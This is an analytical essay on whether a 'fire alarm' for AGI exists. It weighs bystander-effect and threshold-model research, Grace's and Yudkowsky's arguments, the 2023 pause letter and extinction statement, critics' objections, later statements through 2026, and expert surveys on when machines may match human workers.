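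An experiment with over 2,000 online volunteers, described in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, tested how common knowledge affects helping. The volunteers played merchants who each earned a dollar a day at a market. Sometimes the manager needed one merchant's help. Whoever helped lost half a day's earnings, and if nobody helped, everyone lost the whole dollar. The researchers, who included Kyle Thomas and Steven Pinker, varied what each merchant knew about the others' knowledge, for example by having a loudspeaker announce the request. When everyone knew that everyone knew about the request, they found the ordinary bystander effect, in which each person is less likely to help in a larger group, since each merchant could hope that someone else would help.

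One person is enough to report smoke or help the manager, but a halt to AI training fails unless most of the leading developers join. Each developer also has more reason to stop if the others will. Yudkowsky's point about common knowledge is therefore more convincing for a halt than for the smoke experiment he drew it from.

### Bystanders outside the laboratory

Later research confirms that people are less likely to act when others are present, but the effect is usually much smaller than in the smoke experiment. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results covering more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations on average. That is roughly equivalent to a drop from 50% of people helping when alone to 36% helping when others are present. On the same scale, the drop from 75% to 14.5% in the smoke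 experiment is about 1.7 standard deviations.

The effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous, when an attacker was present, and when helping carried a physical risk. It was also weaker when the bystanders were ordinary participants instead of actors told to do nothing, and when they were not strangers. Fischer and colleagues say danger weakens the effect because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly. This fits the theory that people take each other's calm as evidence, because people who already understand a situation have less need of that evidence.

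*The Psychologist* describes an experiment by Peter Fischer in which a man became violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of the participants who were alone went to help her, but only 6% of those who sat with another apparent participant did. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* treats the 2011 analysis as proof that the bystander effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies. This slightly overstates the finding, because the analysis found a weaker effect in dangerous situations generally, and no inhibition only in some of them.

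Footage of real conflicts is even more encouraging. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined 219 surveillance recordings of public arguments and fights in Lancaster, Amsterdam and Cape Town. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander did something to calm the conflict or help the victim, such as blocking an aggressor or pulling him away. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four stepped in. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would help by 1.1.

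This is consistent with the smoke experiment. If each of 16 bystanders acts with a probability of only 14.5%, the rate worked out above for students in groups of three, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.855¹⁶, or about 92%. That is almost exactly the rate the cameras recorded. The calculation is crude, since people in a crowd influence each other and crowds vary in size, but it shows that the presence of others can keep most people from acting even when someone in the crowd nearly always helps. Philpot and colleagues make the same distinction, and say that their study can't determine whether each bystander was less likely to help than he would have been alone. Their figure for help may also be somewhat too high or too low, because they counted gestures as small as a calming open hand, many of the bystanders may have been drinking, and the recordings had no sound, so they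 missed anyone who only spoke.

*A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* concludes from this and similar research that getting bystanders to intervene is not the key problem in serious emergencies. It also cites a camera study in which the level of danger made no difference to whether bystanders intervened. That seems to conflict with the view that danger overcomes the bystander effect, but Philpot and colleagues suggest that any sign of danger may be enough to overcome it.

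Other studies suggest that how involved people feel also matters. Chekroun and Brauer (2002) had actors draw graffiti in a shopping-centre elevator and throw a plastic bottle into the bushes of a neighbourhood park. The presence of others made bystanders less likely to object to the graffiti, but it did not have this effect for the litter, which people felt affected them more personally. Results are mixed in research on sexual violence. *A Systematic Review Exploring Variables Related to Bystander Intervention in Sexual Violence* found 17 studies on the presence of other bystanders, some reporting that it inhibited people and others that it encouraged them.

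Signs of approaching AGI are more like smoke than a street fight. They are ambiguous, there is usually no victim in view, and it's easy to think of a harmless explanation. So the encouraging results from street cameras probably don't apply to AI researchers, and the inhibition Yudkowsky described is plausible among them. But if the effect weakens as danger becomes clearer, researchers should find it easier to act as the evidence improves. Yudkowsky expected them to feel as nervous near the end as before. That would require the evidence to stay ambiguous until very late, so his psychological claim depends on his claim about signs.

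### Ten people with different thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) built a simple model of how a crowd changes its mind once a few people have acted, which none of these experiments shows. He used riots as an example. Each person has a threshold, the share of the group he would have to see join before he joined. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the paper that introduced the model, explains the threshold as the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. People with a threshold of zero, whom Granovetter calls instigators, will riot even if nobody else does.

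His best-known example has a hundred people, but it also works with ten. Suppose their thresholds, counted in people instead of shares, are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with threshold 0 acts alone. The person with threshold 1 sees this and joins in. Two people are now acting, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten are acting.

If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the person at 0 still acts, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting to see at least two people act. One person acts instead of ten, even though the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. An observer would probably describe the first group as alarmed and the second as complacent except for one eccentric, although the two groups hold nearly the same opinions.

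Let F(n) be the number of people whose threshold is n or less. If n people are acting, F(n) people will be acting at the next step, and the process stops when F(n) = n. In the changed group F(1) = 1, so it stops at one person. But F(10) = 10 as well, so if all ten were already acting, they would continue.

In the changed group, one brave person can raise the number acting from one to ten. Suppose the person with a threshold of 9 acts without waiting. Two people are now acting, which brings in both people at 2. That makes four, which brings in those at 3 and 4, and soon everyone has joined. One aim of the 2023 pause letter was to make it easier, in much this way, for people to say they were worried.

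An alarm can have the same effect by giving everyone a reason to leave. If it lowers each threshold above zero by one, the gap closes and all ten leave. It can also work through expectations, as Yudkowsky's alarm does. If each person knows that everybody treats the alarm as the signal to leave, each expects the other nine to go. Nobody's threshold is higher than nine, so they all leave together.

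An alarm matters more when there is a wider gap between people's thresholds for acting. Suppose that in a group of ten, three people will act after seeing 0, 1 and 2 others act, and the other seven each need to see six. The first three act and then the process stops. If one of the seven acts anyway, the count rises to four, which is still too few to move anyone else. The group needs three of the seven to act anyway at about the same time, or an alarm that all of them trust.

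The model therefore does not generally support either Yudkowsky's pessimism or faith in people who speak up early. The outcome depends on the distribution of thresholds, which nobody knows for AI researchers or executives. The distribution must also differ from one action to another. A researcher might sign a letter after seeing fifty colleagues sign, but want to see every rival laboratory stop before asking her own to stop. Signing could therefore spread to every researcher without leading to a similar spread of more demanding actions.

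### Grace's case against the alarm

Grace tentatively accepts that embarrassment makes people less cautious around others, but she doubts that fire alarms cure this or that people are waiting for one. Her main evidence is that people often ignore alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a smoke alarm also rang, the woman who was alone got up to investigate, while people who were with actors stayed where they were. In another filmed experiment, people who heard a fire alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, many growing more nervous. They moved quickly once a person in a vest told them to go. She also mentions the 1979 fire at the Woolworths store in Manchester, which killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Some diners apparently wanted to finish their meals, though she isn't sure how well this explains the deaths.

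Readers found weaknesses in this evidence. Grace had quoted a month's worth of tweets about ignored alarms, and one reader suspected that some came from places with frequent drills, where an alarm is barely evidence of fire. Another expected that a room with two or more genuine participants would usually respond to an alarm. Someone replied with the 38% figure from 1968, but those students saw only smoke and heard no alarm, so it doesn't settle the matter. The professor who appeared in the filmed rerun told Grace that they had also tested three genuine participants together, and he recalled that people were always slower when not alone. His team never wrote up the results, so the claim that alarms fail to cure group paralysis rests on a few films and his recollection.

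She also objects, more theoretically, that if people sometimes ignore alarms, and everyone knows this, hearing one can't make it common knowledge that leaving is not embarrassing. Someone who hears the alarm might worry that this is one of the times when everyone stays. The objection seems right if an alarm has to create strict common knowledge, but it is weaker if an alarm only has to make most people expect that most of the others will leave.

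Grace guesses that alarms help mainly by alerting people who are asleep or in another part of the building. Apart from that, an alarm gives a cautious person an objective excuse to leave. Her friends may doubt that she smells smoke, but she can point to a ringing alarm. Such an excuse can help one person a little without freeing everyone to act at once, and Grace thought in 2021 that there were already plenty for AI. People could ask "have you seen GPT-3?" or cite her survey, in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at about 5%. A reader objected, correctly, that a researcher can answer 5% without treating the risk as serious.

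An alarm may also work as an instruction. In schools and university dormitories, people leave because they will get in trouble if they stay. The dean wrote that rule long before any fire and had no reason to feel embarrassed about it. Grace suggests that institutions likewise decide on cautious policies well ahead of time. An AI company could employ a kind of fire warden who monitors an analysis of how safe its projects are and has the authority to halt them. She adds that people had to build fire alarms, and that if AI has no equivalent, it is because nobody has built one.

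This partly solves the problem people had when discussing the 2022 alarm, that nobody could say what leaving the building would mean for AGI, because whoever builds the alarm has to decide that in advance. However, it requires an institution competent enough to write the rule and follow it under pressure. Yudkowsky's law of continued failure implies that the institutions that most need such a rule are the least likely to adopt one, so the suggestion will appeal mainly to people who already doubt the law.

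### How concern builds without an alarm

Grace thinks groups normally respond to danger through conversation. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another says it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. Each remark makes the next one easier, until the group is either worried or reassured. Embarrassment distorts this process but seldom stops it. She once heard a loud bang in a city square with colleagues, who joked about it and then changed the subject. She kept worrying and discreetly looked it up on her phone. She thinks the jokes were also a test, and that the group might have become alarmed if someone had replied by talking seriously about bombs.

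She gives several cases in which societies became cautious without any moment that convinced everyone. A few biologists worried about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and their concern grew into the Asilomar conference of 1975, although some scientists opposed them to the end. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence of damage to the ozone layer, and several countries then banned some uses of the chemicals responsible. The ozone case fits her account less well than she suggests. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, the main treaty on these chemicals, in 1987, two years after scientists announced the hole over Antarctica. Many people would call the hole an alarm, but the national bans of the 1970s came before that announcement.

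Large groups also divide into sides. The first person to leave the building risks her reputation, but those who follow her soon have each other's support and may start to look down on the people still inside. Expressing fear can then win approval within their group. Grace notes that people often worry loudly about things with little evidence behind them, which would be odd if fear were always shameful. If this has happened with AI, a person who calls for action may be pleasing her friends, and embarrassment no longer explains much about who speaks out.

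She is not certain that groups are wrong to ignore smoke. People might overreact when alone, and being with others might correct this. She also finds that people hesitate to do many things in front of others that have nothing to do with fear, such as wearing a cape, or leaving a room because hundred-dollar bills seem to be falling past the window. She calls people "groupstruck" when onlookers hold them back in this way, and suspects that fear of looking afraid is just one part of a broader reluctance to stand out.

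One reader accepted that most risks come without an alarm but saw this as bad news. The reader argued that unless someone builds a way to create common knowledge, people will act too late, as they did with COVID-19, the Challenger space shuttle, Chernobyl and global warming. This is the best reply to Grace, but Challenger shows a different problem. Engineers objected the night before the launch and managers overruled them, so speaking up early was possible but not enough. Grace had conceded that the gradual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge", so she and this reader disagree mostly about how often it works in time.

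Another reader argued that a fire alarm works by reminding people of fire, since nearly everyone has been burned or has seen a building on fire. Hardly anyone has a comparable memory of a machine more intelligent than people. If the reader is right, an AGI alarm would be harder to build than a fire alarm, even for an institution that wanted one.

### What each view predicts for 2023

Neither writer was describing 2023, so the predictions in the last two rows below are inferences from their general views.

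| | Yudkowsky | Grace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What embarrassment does | Most people don't act, and they mistake fear of judgement for doubt about the evidence | People act later and less than they should, but they do act |
| How this changes before AGI | Very little | Evidence and discussion keep moving opinion |
| What an individual should do | Act now, because the hesitation will not lift | Allow for her own bias towards calm, and make it easier for others to speak |
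| Effect of many respected people voicing alarm at once | People can say more, but costly action still feels unsafe | The next people find it easier to speak, and then to act |
| The years afterwards | The same hesitation, and continued dispute over whether it is time | More concern and more action, perhaps with rival camps |

A letter with thousands of signatures is consistent with both views, since Yudkowsky expected support from famous people to widen what others could say. The views differ about what happens next. If Grace is right, small steps should lead to more demanding ones, and people who had kept quiet should say that earlier speakers made it easier for them to speak up. If Yudkowsky is right, talking will become easier, but anyone who proposes a real sacrifice will still expect to look foolish.

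Both views are hard to refute. Grace does not say how fast concern should grow, so a weak response could still count as slow growth. She also describes worry about COVID-19 as rising and falling in waves, so a drop in concern a year after a letter would not refute her. Yudkowsky can point to whatever nervousness remains, and there will always be some. The fairest test is whether people take lasting action that requires sacrifice, because his view gives little reason to expect it and hers gives some.

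How quickly a society becomes cautious matters as much as whether it does, since it gains nothing by becoming suitably cautious five years after AGI. Grace is more pessimistic about the timing than her general argument suggests. She writes in a footnote that she is more worried about AI than most people are, and that she suspects people will coordinate to act too late.

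## What did scientists and executives sign, and who objected?

In 2017 Yudkowsky acknowledged that more respected people might come forward with worries about AGI. Hundreds did so within eleven weeks in the spring of 2023. Most of them signed one or both of two short documents. The requests in the two documents differ considerably, and neither document contains a date for AGI.

### From GPT-4 to the extinction statement

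OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. It called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would check that everyone followed them. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue.

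On 29 March Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. Stuart Russell also signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, one of three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. By August 2026 the count was 31,810. Some accounts give more than 50,000, which probably includes unverified names. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that early lists contained false signatures, including those of China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who opposed the pause. The institute then began to verify each new name.

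The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the letter. According to Fortune (2023), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saw it as a "conversation starter" written in a good spirit, and he wanted regulation but no moratorium.

The letter comes closest to a forecast when it says that AI systems are "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". It is more definite about when to act. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent reviews before training new systems, and to limit how fast the computing power used to create them grows. The signatories replied, "That point is now."

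Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. In a Time article on 29 March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wanted governments to track every specialised AI chip sold and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. AI had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea to the systems of 2023, and he thought making a superhuman system safe could take at least half as long. He again gave no date for AGI, and thought a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing.

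On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, announced that he had left Google. He had not signed the pause letter. He told the New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly while he worked there. He also thought a halt in America would leave the work to China.

Hinton had also come to think the danger was nearer. He had expected machines smarter than people to be thirty to fifty years away, or more, but now said five to twenty, without much confidence. He based this on a comparison with the human brain, which has about 100 trillion connections between its cells. He put the largest language models at a trillion connections at most, yet GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He concluded that the models may have a better way of learning than people do. Copies of a model can also share what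 each has learned almost at once, without having to explain it as people do. The comparison is loose, because some of GPT-4's advantage must come from training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

Hinton's change of mind conflicts with one passage of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Yudkowsky writes there that leading scientists would be convinced AGI was imminent only if they saw how to build it themselves, stopped finding their own work difficult, or marveled at how clever their AI was in conversation. He adds that an AI clever enough to do that would already be AGI. Hinton was impressed in roughly this last way, but he estimated that AGI was still years away. A reader who came to the essay after ChatGPT's release noticed the same problem and asked whether the chatbot was already AGI, since it seemed smart in conversation.

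The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories that day. This time the heads of the leading companies signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and two senior Microsoft executives also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta had not signed.

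Some people who opposed the pause later signed the extinction statement. ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to ‘Pause’ on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023) listed Bill Gates among the pause's opponents in April, and he signed the statement in May.

### What the extinction statement leaves open

The sentence makes no request to anyone in particular. It also gives no date or probability, so people could sign it whether they expected AGI in three years or in 2100. In its press release, the centre wrote only of "advanced, future AI systems", and its director, Dan Hendrycks, said it was not too early to set up institutions.

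Readers therefore had to guess what the signatories believed about timing. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, guessed that most of them thought runaway AI was "a way off yet". They reasoned that company heads who feared that their present or next systems might kill everyone should shut down their data centres at once. The inference is shaky, because an executive who fears a rival's system more than his own has a reason to carry on, and a small chance of extinction within a few years might justify making the risk a global priority without persuading him to close his company.

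Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, had the opposite impression. That September he said that leaders of AI companies and leading researchers had moved their expectations for AGI from decades away to one or two years. He gave no names or numbers, and he was campaigning for regulation, so his report is weak evidence too. Still, people who followed the subject closely could read the same list of names and reach opposite conclusions about how soon the signatories expected AGI, so the statement did not settle the question that Yudkowsky's wording is mostly about.

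Signing the statement did not necessarily mean that a person was worried about extinction. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, then explained on his blog that he had been thinking of the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and had not focused on the word "extinction".

### Making it safe to speak

Tegmark described his purpose to the journalist Reed Albergotti in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (2023). He had sensed a lot of "pent up anxiety" about the speed of progress, which people kept to themselves because they feared being called "Luddite scaremongers". He said his key goal was "to make people feel safe having the conversation", and that he had never expected an immediate pause.

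Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm lets people who have been hiding their worry act without losing face. Tegmark described AI researchers in nearly the same terms and said the letter would free them. In the preamble to its statement, the Center for AI Safety acknowledged that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. It used the technical term, saying the statement was meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts share that concern.

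A public list of names suits this purpose well, like a student telling the whole class that the instructor will be late. Each signatory sees the other names and knows that the others can see hers and that newspapers will print the famous ones.

By June 2023, it was probably close to common knowledge among people who work on AI that hundreds of respected experts took the risk of extinction from AI seriously. An alarm in Yudkowsky's sense requires common knowledge of a different claim, that AGI is near enough that people should act now, even if acting requires sacrifices, and that nobody will look foolish for doing so. Common knowledge of the first claim makes the second less embarrassing to state, but the first does not imply the second. Many signatories of the extinction statement accepted the first claim and had just declined to sign a letter that came close to asserting the second.

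Tegmark gave this account after the pause had failed to happen, when he had a reason to say he had wanted something else, and the letter's text reads as a serious request. But the signatories' behaviour fits his account. Some signed even though they thought six months was far too short, because they wanted others to see how many people were worried. Organisers of a later debate on pausing AI could not find anyone to argue for a six-month pause. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) concluded six months after the letter that the campaigners had failed to win a pause but had "helped normalize expressing deep AI fears".

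Hinton's case fits less well. By his own account, he had kept quiet because of his employer, and common knowledge does little to help someone in that position. He solved the problem by resigning at 75, an age when it is easier to leave a job than it is in mid-career.

### "AI poses risks today"

Objections came within days, some from researchers the letter had cited. The first paper it cites as evidence of "profound risks" is a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of ever larger language models, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On 31 March the four responded through Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognise it, but objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed them. They wrote that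 companies were meanwhile exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose what they train their models on and to take responsibility for what the models produce.

Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). She also pointed out that nobody had specified what would count as more powerful than GPT-4.

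The four who wrote "Stochastic Parrots" said the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms of AI. This is a little unfair, because its signatories did ask about propaganda and lost jobs, and they wanted companies to be liable for the damage AI causes. But they wrote nothing about the people who label data and filter violent content for low pay, which was one of the harms the four had in mind.

Others made similar objections through the year. In May, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute responded to Hinton by warning against science fiction "dressed up as science". They thought today's problems deserved the attention (Mittelstadt and Wachter, 2023). Before the British government's AI summit in November, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere and helped invent the design behind today's chatbots, called doomsday scenarios a distraction from immediate risks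 such as mass-produced misinformation (*AI doomsday warnings a distraction from the danger it already poses*).

The journal Nature took the same side in June, in an editorial whose headline was almost a paraphrase of Yudkowsky's forecast. *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* gives two main reasons. It argues that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race to build one, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It adds that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and excludes others.

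Both reasons concern the effects of talking about extinction, not its likelihood. If the danger were real, the race would be a reason to talk about it more carefully, and hardly a reason to stop. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) criticized the editorial for dismissing the worry "without engagement", although it showed little sympathy for the people it called AGI doomsters. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), a reply to Nature, quoted the editorial's closing lines, which call stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and contrast them with discussion of "actual risks".

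The better versions of the objection address the danger itself. Lazar and colleagues argued that a malicious or careless person with an AI's help could do whatever harm a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. They also distrusted executives who wanted both to profit from AI and to be the ones protecting people from it. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that even a flawed, rather stupid system connected to nuclear weapons could kill millions, and that work on such present dangers would also reduce later ones. Brauner and Chan, who take the risk of extinction seriously, agree in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with current problems could help to prevent it, and they see no need to choose between the two goals.

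Lazar and colleagues also argued that runaway AI was less urgent because it would require a major scientific advance "that we cannot anticipate". Yudkowsky would draw the opposite conclusion from the same premise, because an advance nobody can anticipate might be close. This disagreement seems to matter more than the one about present harms, since a government could regulate both data labelling and large training runs in the same year.

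### LeCun and Ng

LeCun objected for different reasons. At a press event in Paris in June 2023, he called the idea that AI posed a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", as Fortune (2023) reported. He had "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, but he thought this was many years away and trusted engineers to keep the machines safe. He said the machines would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that people would not build a system if they realised it was unsafe.

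In an interview with The Hub, he explained how he expected this to work. Engineers would first build systems with human-like abilities but much less intelligence, and run them in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where they could turn the program off. Then they would make the systems smarter step by step. That April he told Andrew Ng, in a conversation reproduced in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, that he found it very improbable that people smart enough to build a superintelligent system would not be smart enough to give it good objectives.

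Building step by step is a serious proposal, and engineers have made most dangerous machines tolerably safe this way. It works if the failures of weak systems resemble those of strong ones, which LeCun assumed and Yudkowsky denies. LeCun's remark about not building unsafe systems is much weaker, because it assumes that people will know in time and that their competitors will also stop. The pause letter's main complaint was that the laboratories were in an "out-of-control race". The argument from smartness also treats building something and specifying what it should do as one skill, but people often build things before they can say precisely what they want from them.

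Ng, who had years earlier compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, thought a pause premature. He wrote in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, a week after the talk with LeCun, that "AI doomsayers" had "stoked widespread fear" with unlikely scenarios. The extinction statement troubled him more because he respected many of the scientists who signed it. He responded with a letter to his readers, *Existential Risk?*, headlined "I Don't Get It!", and then recorded a conversation with Hinton. The two agreed that AI scientists, who still have no consensus about the risks, should reach a rough one, as climate scientists had about warming.

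In a later letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng still deeply disagrees that AI may cause extinction, though he respects the honesty of people who sincerely believe it. He also reports, with some relief, that a British study of messages designed to raise alarm found that the one about extinction largely failed.

### Did the laboratory heads dismiss the worry?

Open letters can't show whether claim 3 was right about the average researcher. It is easier to check the claim's prediction that the heads of major research groups would keep mocking the fear of extinction and pointing to present harms instead.

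| Who | Position in 2023 | On extinction | Argued from present harms? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman, Hassabis, Amodei | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Signed the statement | No |
| LeCun | Chief AI scientist at Meta | "Preposterously ridiculous" | Not mainly |
| Gomez | Head of Cohere | A distraction | Yes |
| Ng | Former head of Google Brain, by then in AI education | Unlikely | Not mainly |
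| Gebru, Bender and co-authors | University and institute researchers critical of the companies | Hypothetical | Yes |
| Nature's editors | Scientific journal | "Fearmongering" | Yes |

If one dismissive laboratory head is enough, LeCun makes claim 3 true. As a claim about the prevailing opinion among the heads of the leading laboratories, it was wrong in 2023, because the three whose companies were furthest ahead all signed a one-sentence statement about extinction. Opinion could swing back before AGI arrives, which would make claim 3 true, but the later statements show no sign of this.

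Yudkowsky predicted the argument accurately. His 2017 version used the phrase "real, respectable concerns", and the phrase in Nature six years later was "actual risks". But most of the people who made it did not run laboratories. Many had worked on bias and labour for years and were among the companies' harshest critics, and their concern had not always been treated as respectable. Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's team on the ethics of AI, and both lost their jobs there after a dispute that began with the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. Yudkowsky pictured talk of present harms as a way of avoiding an uncomfortable subject, but it would be unfair to read these critics' objection that way.

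Yudkowsky also did not foresee that executives would concede the danger and keep building. He expected that they would have to ridicule the fear in order to continue. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei instead signed a statement about extinction in May and kept their training programmes. The failure of claim 3 is therefore less reassuring than it might have been, because the forecast mattered mainly as an explanation of why laboratories would not stop.

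### Was 2023 a panic?

Claim 4, about the film, bad reasoning, accidental timing and trivial dangers, applies only if there was a general panic. Some critics were sure there had been one, and called it a "technopanic", meaning fear of a new technology that far exceeds the danger. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* cites an article by the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt that calls 2023 "the year of AI panic". It traces the story back to June 2022, when Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's chatbot was conscious. When OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, people tried it with his story in mind. On this account, a sensational news story prepared the public to panic, and products that anyone could use then set off the panic.

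Films are connected to the warnings, but more loosely than Yudkowsky predicted. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* argues that nuclear weapons and the films that followed them, from *The Day the Earth Stood Still* to *Godzilla*, taught audiences to expect that uncontrolled science would destroy them. That may well explain why the idea of AI extinction felt familiar, but not why people became worried in March 2023, since the films had been around for decades. The closest match to the forecast is one viewer, President Biden. Bruce Reed, a White House aide, said Biden had found more to worry about after watching the latest *Mission: Impossible*, whose villain is a rogue AI. The film came out in July, four months after the pause letter.

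The forecast also did badly on the other details. The letter named GPT-4 and appeared two weeks after its release, so real progress prompted it. Nobody can know yet whether the timing also matches the true distance to AGI. The signatories wrote about extinction and loss of control, which Yudkowsky considers the main danger. The quality of the reasoning is harder to judge, because the extinction statement contains none.

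This was probably not a general panic, though. Albergotti observed that companies and consumers had only sped up their use of AI in the six months after the letter, and frightened people do not usually rush to adopt what frightens them. Claim 4 probably remains untested, but if 2023 was a panic, Yudkowsky was wrong about most of its features.

### Later letters and statements

Later documents went further than those of 2023, sometimes in how near they put AGI and sometimes in their demands. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, asked for three American policies to address both present harms and emerging threats, which suggests that the people focused on each disagreed less than it had seemed. In February 2024 the institute and the Elders, a group of former statesmen and other public figures, asked world leaders to take a longer view of climate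 change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. That letter drew 2,672 signatures.

In May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and more than twenty colleagues came closer to giving a date. Writing in the journal Science, they urged readers to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical fields within that decade or the next. Many eminent people were thus warning that such AI could be near, but the period they gave runs to about 2040, and they described the outcome only as possible.

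The superintelligence statement of October 2025 made the largest demand, a ban on developing AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. Instead of ending after six months, the ban would last until there was both broad scientific agreement that such AI could be built safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". This was closer to the position Yudkowsky took in Time, though the signatories wanted to ban superintelligence itself, while he wanted to halt the large training runs that might lead to it.

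By August 2026 the superintelligence statement had 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign. The text mentions that leading companies aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade, but a signatory could doubt that they will succeed and still want to forbid the attempt.

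Public confidence that the danger was near did not rise steadily. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that by the end of 2025 the organisers of calls for international "red lines" on AI were on the defensive, partly because of talk of an AI bubble. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which a broad coalition supported and which warns against replacing people in ever more roles and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. Three years earlier, the "Stochastic Parrots" authors had accused the institute of neglecting the concentration of power.

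Another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July 2026. In September, Hinton and Bengio published a paper whose other authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark work for two of the companies the pause letter had asked to stop.

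## Did the warnings produce agreement that everyone could see?

The signatories of 2023 made their own views public, but their lists of names could not show what the researchers who hadn't signed thought, or what researchers believed about each other's views. Surveys can show some of this. To test claim 1, surveyors need only ask experts how near AGI is and see whether their answers converge. To test claim 2, they need to measure both the share of people who favour some action that requires sacrifice and what people believe that share to be. Both figures must be above half for even the looser kind of common knowledge. Surveyors have often collected the first figure but hardly ever the second.

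### When researchers expect machines to do everything

AI Impacts, the project for which Katja Grace wrote her case against fire alarms, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading machine-learning venues. Yudkowsky cited the first, from 2016, in his essay. Some respondents estimate when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others, chosen at random, estimate when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The surveyors fit a curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

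The figures below up to 2023 come mostly from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). AI Impacts published the latest survey only in September 2026, and the figures from it come from an account on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap in years |
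| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

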